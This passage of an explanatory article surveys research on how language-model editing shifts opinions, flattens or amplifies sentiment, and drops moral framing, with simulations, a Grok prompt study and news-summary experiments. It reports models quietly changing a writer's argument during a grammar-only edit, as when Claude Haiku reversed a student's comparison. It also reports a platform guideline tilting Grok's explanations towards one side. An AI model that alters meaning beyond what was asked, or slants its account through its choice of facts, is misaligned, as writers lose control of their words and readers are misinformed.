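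$$\text{final shift} = \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-m)} \times \text{shift from one edit}$$

In this case the multiplier is 0.8/0.28, or 2.86. If the friends are more stubborn, with $\lambda$ at 0.6, the multiplier is only 0.625, so the final shift is smaller than the shift from a single edit. For larger networks, the rule gives the shift in the average opinion if everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others.

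Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, using the shifts they had measured for Gemma. When 60% of users had the model edit every post, the average opinion on abortion eventually moved by up to 8.9 times the shift from one round of edits.

These multipliers follow from the model's assumptions that users treat each edited post as the writer's real opinion and that nothing outside the network influences them. In the gun control experiment by Argyle and colleagues, real opinions changed no more with an AI assistant than without one. But the experiment covered a single conversation with at most four suggestions, so it couldn't have detected a slow drift. Tsirtsis and colleagues say a large study on a real platform is still needed.

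### Grok's explanations of posts about abortion

A platform can also introduce bias through the instructions it gives a model. On X, formerly Twitter, the "Explain this post" button prompts the model Grok to write three short points of context about a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated this feature from X's published prompt and ran it five times on each of 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. This produced 1,170 claims, and they had GPT-5.4 label the stance of each one.

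For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's stance and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported it and 4% opposed it. The gap alone is weak evidence of bias, because the two sets of posts may differ in other ways, such as how many factual statements they contain.

The better evidence comes from removing X's four guidelines one at a time while keeping the posts the same. One guideline is to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Including it widened the gap in support by an estimated 20 percentage points, and without it the gap was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

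Grok could show this bias without stating anything false. In the examples given to GPT-5.4, a statistic about the medical risks of abortion counts as a claim against abortion, and one about its safety counts as a claim in favour. An explanation can therefore favour one side through its choice of facts, and fact-checking each claim wouldn't reveal this. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that the European Union's AI Act and Digital Services Act probably don't cover such biases, since the content is neither illegal nor clearly disinformation.

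### Changed conclusions in essays

Language models can change an essay's argument even when asked to correct only the grammar. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 essays on self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. They had GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku edit the first drafts and compared the results with the students' own revisions.

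One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars and concluded that America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked for a grammar edit, changed the comparison to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses it. Haiku kept the conclusion, although the comparison no longer supported it, but removed "perhaps" and added a point about production costs. Haiku had also been given an expert's comments on the draft, which might explain the added point but probably not the reversal.

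In a second experiment, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o mini. Among those who had it write much of their text, the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher than among people without AI. Some of that difference may arise because people with no firm opinion are more willing to let the model write for them. The heavy users also felt their essays were less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the people who wrote alone.

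### Feeling lost in rephrased posts

Rephrasing can weaken a feeling even when the user asks to keep it. Wang, Eshghi, Ding and Gopal of Warwick Business School showed this in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2025, using 50,000 tweets about climate change from 2019 to 2021. They had a language model paraphrase each tweet within Twitter's length limit and measured the sentiment before and after. According to Warwick Business School's *How generative AI distorts human sentiment*, they used GPT-4 in an earlier version of the work and scored sentiment with VADER, the rule-based scorer also used in SENSESHIFT.

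Maddox (2026) reports in *When AI Polishes Our Words, Does It Polish Away Our Feelings?* that strongly positive tweets became less positive, and strongly negative ones less negative, after a language model polished them. Negative feeling weakened more, so the tweets became slightly more positive on average. Telling the model to preserve the sentiment or only correct the grammar did not remove the effect, nor did using a more advanced model. Thousands of Amazon product reviews showed the same pattern.

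A paraphrase can also change the direction of the sentiment. In an example from *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025), Amazon's sentiment service scored a human-written text 0.58 for negative and 0.01 for positive, but scored Llama's paraphrase 0.08 for negative and 0.21 for positive. Some paraphrases in that study conveyed a different sentiment despite a high similarity score.

These changes matter to researchers who use posts to measure public opinion. Wang and colleagues repeated an earlier study of how the COVID-19 pandemic affected the sentiment of climate tweets, first with the original tweets and then with the paraphrases. Most of the relationships kept their direction, but some became weaker, and the statistical significance of some factors changed. Some researchers rephrase posts so that a program can sort them by topic more easily. *Identifying Public Response Topics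 to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention* used this method on replies to the US health agency, and it includes a warning that rephrasing may soften or alter what people meant.

ScienceBlog's *AI Writing Tools Quietly Neutralize Human Emotions* describes two corrections that Wang and colleagues propose. The first uses a model to estimate the original sentiment from the rephrased text, and the second fine-tunes the language model so that its paraphrases keep more of the feeling. Both worked to some extent in the team's tests.

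Estimating the original sentiment suits surveys of many posts, where errors in both directions can cancel out. It is less useful for a single post, because a mild paraphrase could come from a calm writer or a furious one. It also requires knowing which posts AI has rephrased, which is rarely clear on a real platform. Fine-tuning avoids both problems, but only for people who use the fine-tuned model.

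### More emotion in local news

*LLMs Enhance Emotional Expression While Maintaining Analytical Depth in News Writing* (Mazzone, Harlan and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite effect. Eleven models rewrote 3,623 pieces from the Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service. The 39,853 rewrites expressed more emotion than the originals, with no apparent loss of analytical thinking.

The reported increase, measured as Cohen's $d$, was 0.33 for headlines and 0.83 for articles. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average rewritten headline was more emotional than about 63% of the human ones, and the average rewritten article was more emotional than about 80%.

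Abdulhai and colleagues also found that the models' edits added emotional language. When making general revisions to the student essays, the models increased positive words by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%. Students who revised their own drafts typically changed either by less than 5%.

### Why the results differ

The starting texts probably explain much of the difference. Some tweets about climate change are furious or enthusiastic, while local news reports are usually restrained. If a model moves every text towards the same intermediate level of emotion, it will make those tweets calmer and the news more emotional.

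The formula from the network model can illustrate this if $x$ now stands for the strength of the emotion, from 0 to 1. With $m$ at 0.6 and $\nu$ at 0.4, an angry tweet at 0.9 falls to 0.70, while a dry news report at 0.1 rises to 0.22. The student essays also fit this explanation if they were fairly plain to begin with. But the explanation remains a guess until someone gives one model the same instruction for texts ranging from flat to furious and scores them all the same way.

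The tasks also differed in how much new material they allowed. The tweets had to keep their meaning and stay within a character limit, but a model rewriting a whole news article has more room to add vivid details, like the snow and telephone booth that LaMDA added to a description of a man in the street.

The measures may also account for some of the difference. VADER raises a text's score for exclamation marks and capitals, so a tweet can lose points just because its punctuation becomes more conventional. Abdulhai and colleagues instead counted words that a dictionary associates with each emotion. One essay edited by GPT-5-mini describes investment in self-driving cars as "the responsible course". A word list probably counts "responsible" as positive, though the phrase doesn't express strong feeling. Separate counts of positive and negative words can also both rise while a single score that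 subtracts one from the other barely changes.

Whether a text is positive or negative can also become clearer as its feeling weakens. In *Can Large Language Models (or Humans) Disentangle Text?* (2024), a classifier distinguished positive Amazon reviews from negative ones slightly better after GPT-4 had paraphrased them. The paraphrases may still have expressed weaker feeling, because "I was disappointed with this kettle" is milder than a sarcastic rant but easier to classify. Even when the models were told to remove the sentiment, the classifier could still identify it 75.7% of the time in the best result, which came from GPT-4. People did about equally well at the same task.

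### Moral wording in news summaries

Journalists sometimes use or quote strong language to show how people judge an event. In *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025) argue that a summary should preserve this moral framing. Their example is an article that quotes campaign groups' harsh criticism of a US climate plan. The summary "The NGOs criticized the US plan" is accurate but doesn't convey how strongly they condemned it.

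The study compared five ways of prompting a model to summarise 60 news articles in up to 200 words each. Human annotators had already marked the morally loaded words in each article. The table shows the average number of these words that the summaries by Llama 3 70B kept. The factual score comes from a program that writes questions about the article and checks whether the summary answers them correctly.

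| Instruction | Moral words kept | Factual score |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the article | 5.85 | 3.76 |
| Preserve its moral framing | 6.49 | 3.45 |
| List the moral words first, then keep them | 7.31 | 3.77 |
| Keep the words that a trained classifier found | 8.75 | 3.70 |
| Keep the words that people had marked | 10.02 | 3.72 |

Giving the model a list of words preserved the framing better than asking it to do so, and hardly affected the factual score. Readers noticed less of a difference. They highlighted the passages they considered morally framed and rated from 1 to 5 how well each summary preserved them. Plain summaries averaged 3.15, and those that used the words marked by people averaged 3.33. The classifier's list did about as well as the human one, so a newsroom wouldn't need people to mark every article.

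Keeping the words therefore preserves only part of the framing. The human evaluations suggested that keeping direct quotations also matters, and they showed a risk that the model adds moral language to neutral parts of an article.

Quotations are the clearest case for keeping emotive words. If a campaigner calls a plan "a betrayal", their use of that word is a checkable fact, and summarising it as "expressed concern" misreports them. When a journalist uses the same word without attributing it to anyone, it expresses the journalist's own judgement, which a reader who wants neutral news may reasonably want removed.

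### Feeling as information

The argument for keeping feeling applies beyond journalism, because a feeling can tell a reader something that the stated facts don't. Take two invented messages to a landlord:

> The boiler has been off since Monday. Could someone have a look at it?

> The boiler has been off since Monday and I am at my wits' end.

A neutral rewrite of either message might be "The boiler has been off since Monday." This keeps the only checkable fact about the boiler but removes anything that would help a landlord with one engineer decide which flat the engineer should visit first.

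The argument requires only that people tend to sound more upset when a problem affects them more. If they do, anger or distress is evidence of how serious a complaint is. Once a rewriter has given both messages the same wording, nobody can recover that evidence from the text. Maddox compares the effect to a thermometer that nudges very hot and very cold readings towards room temperature. In the *PNAS Nexus* study, negative feeling weakened more than positive feeling, so a company that reads polished reviews could conclude that its customers are happier than they are.

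Anger is an unreliable guide to how serious a problem is, so it should get less weight, but it shouldn't be hidden, especially from a reader who can't ask questions. Some people are furious about small problems, while others report a disaster politely. A landlord who always helps the angriest tenant first also gives the others a reason to shout. It would be fairer to ask whether anyone in the flat is ill or very young.

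As with the terrified witness, a rewriter could also report the feeling in neutral language: "The tenant is very distressed and says the boiler has been off since Monday." This keeps most of the information, but the rewriter has to judge how strong the feeling was, and the reader can't check that judgement without the original.

### Showing both versions

Another reply is to give readers both versions, with the calm one first and the original a click away. A tool such as MALLET, which tones down news, could work this way. A moderator who reads abusive messages all day could work mostly from neutral versions and open an original only when its exact wording matters.

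This answers much of the argument, but only if readers know when to open the original. The landlord who sees two identical neutral messages has no reason to open one of them first. A short note beside each calm version, such as "strongly worded" or "the writer sounds frightened", would help. Readers would also learn from it that the text has been softened, which many say they want to know when they read news.

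Offering readers both versions doesn't help when the writer used the AI before posting, because only the polished text is published. The writer then needs to see both, preferably with every changed claim marked. The student whose comparison Claude Haiku reversed could then have caught the mistake. A gradual shift is harder to notice. Tsirtsis and colleagues imagine a user who writes that AI "might be a useful tool" in education and gets back a post that begins "Let's embrace the potential of AI". The user finds it more engaging than the draft and publishes it.
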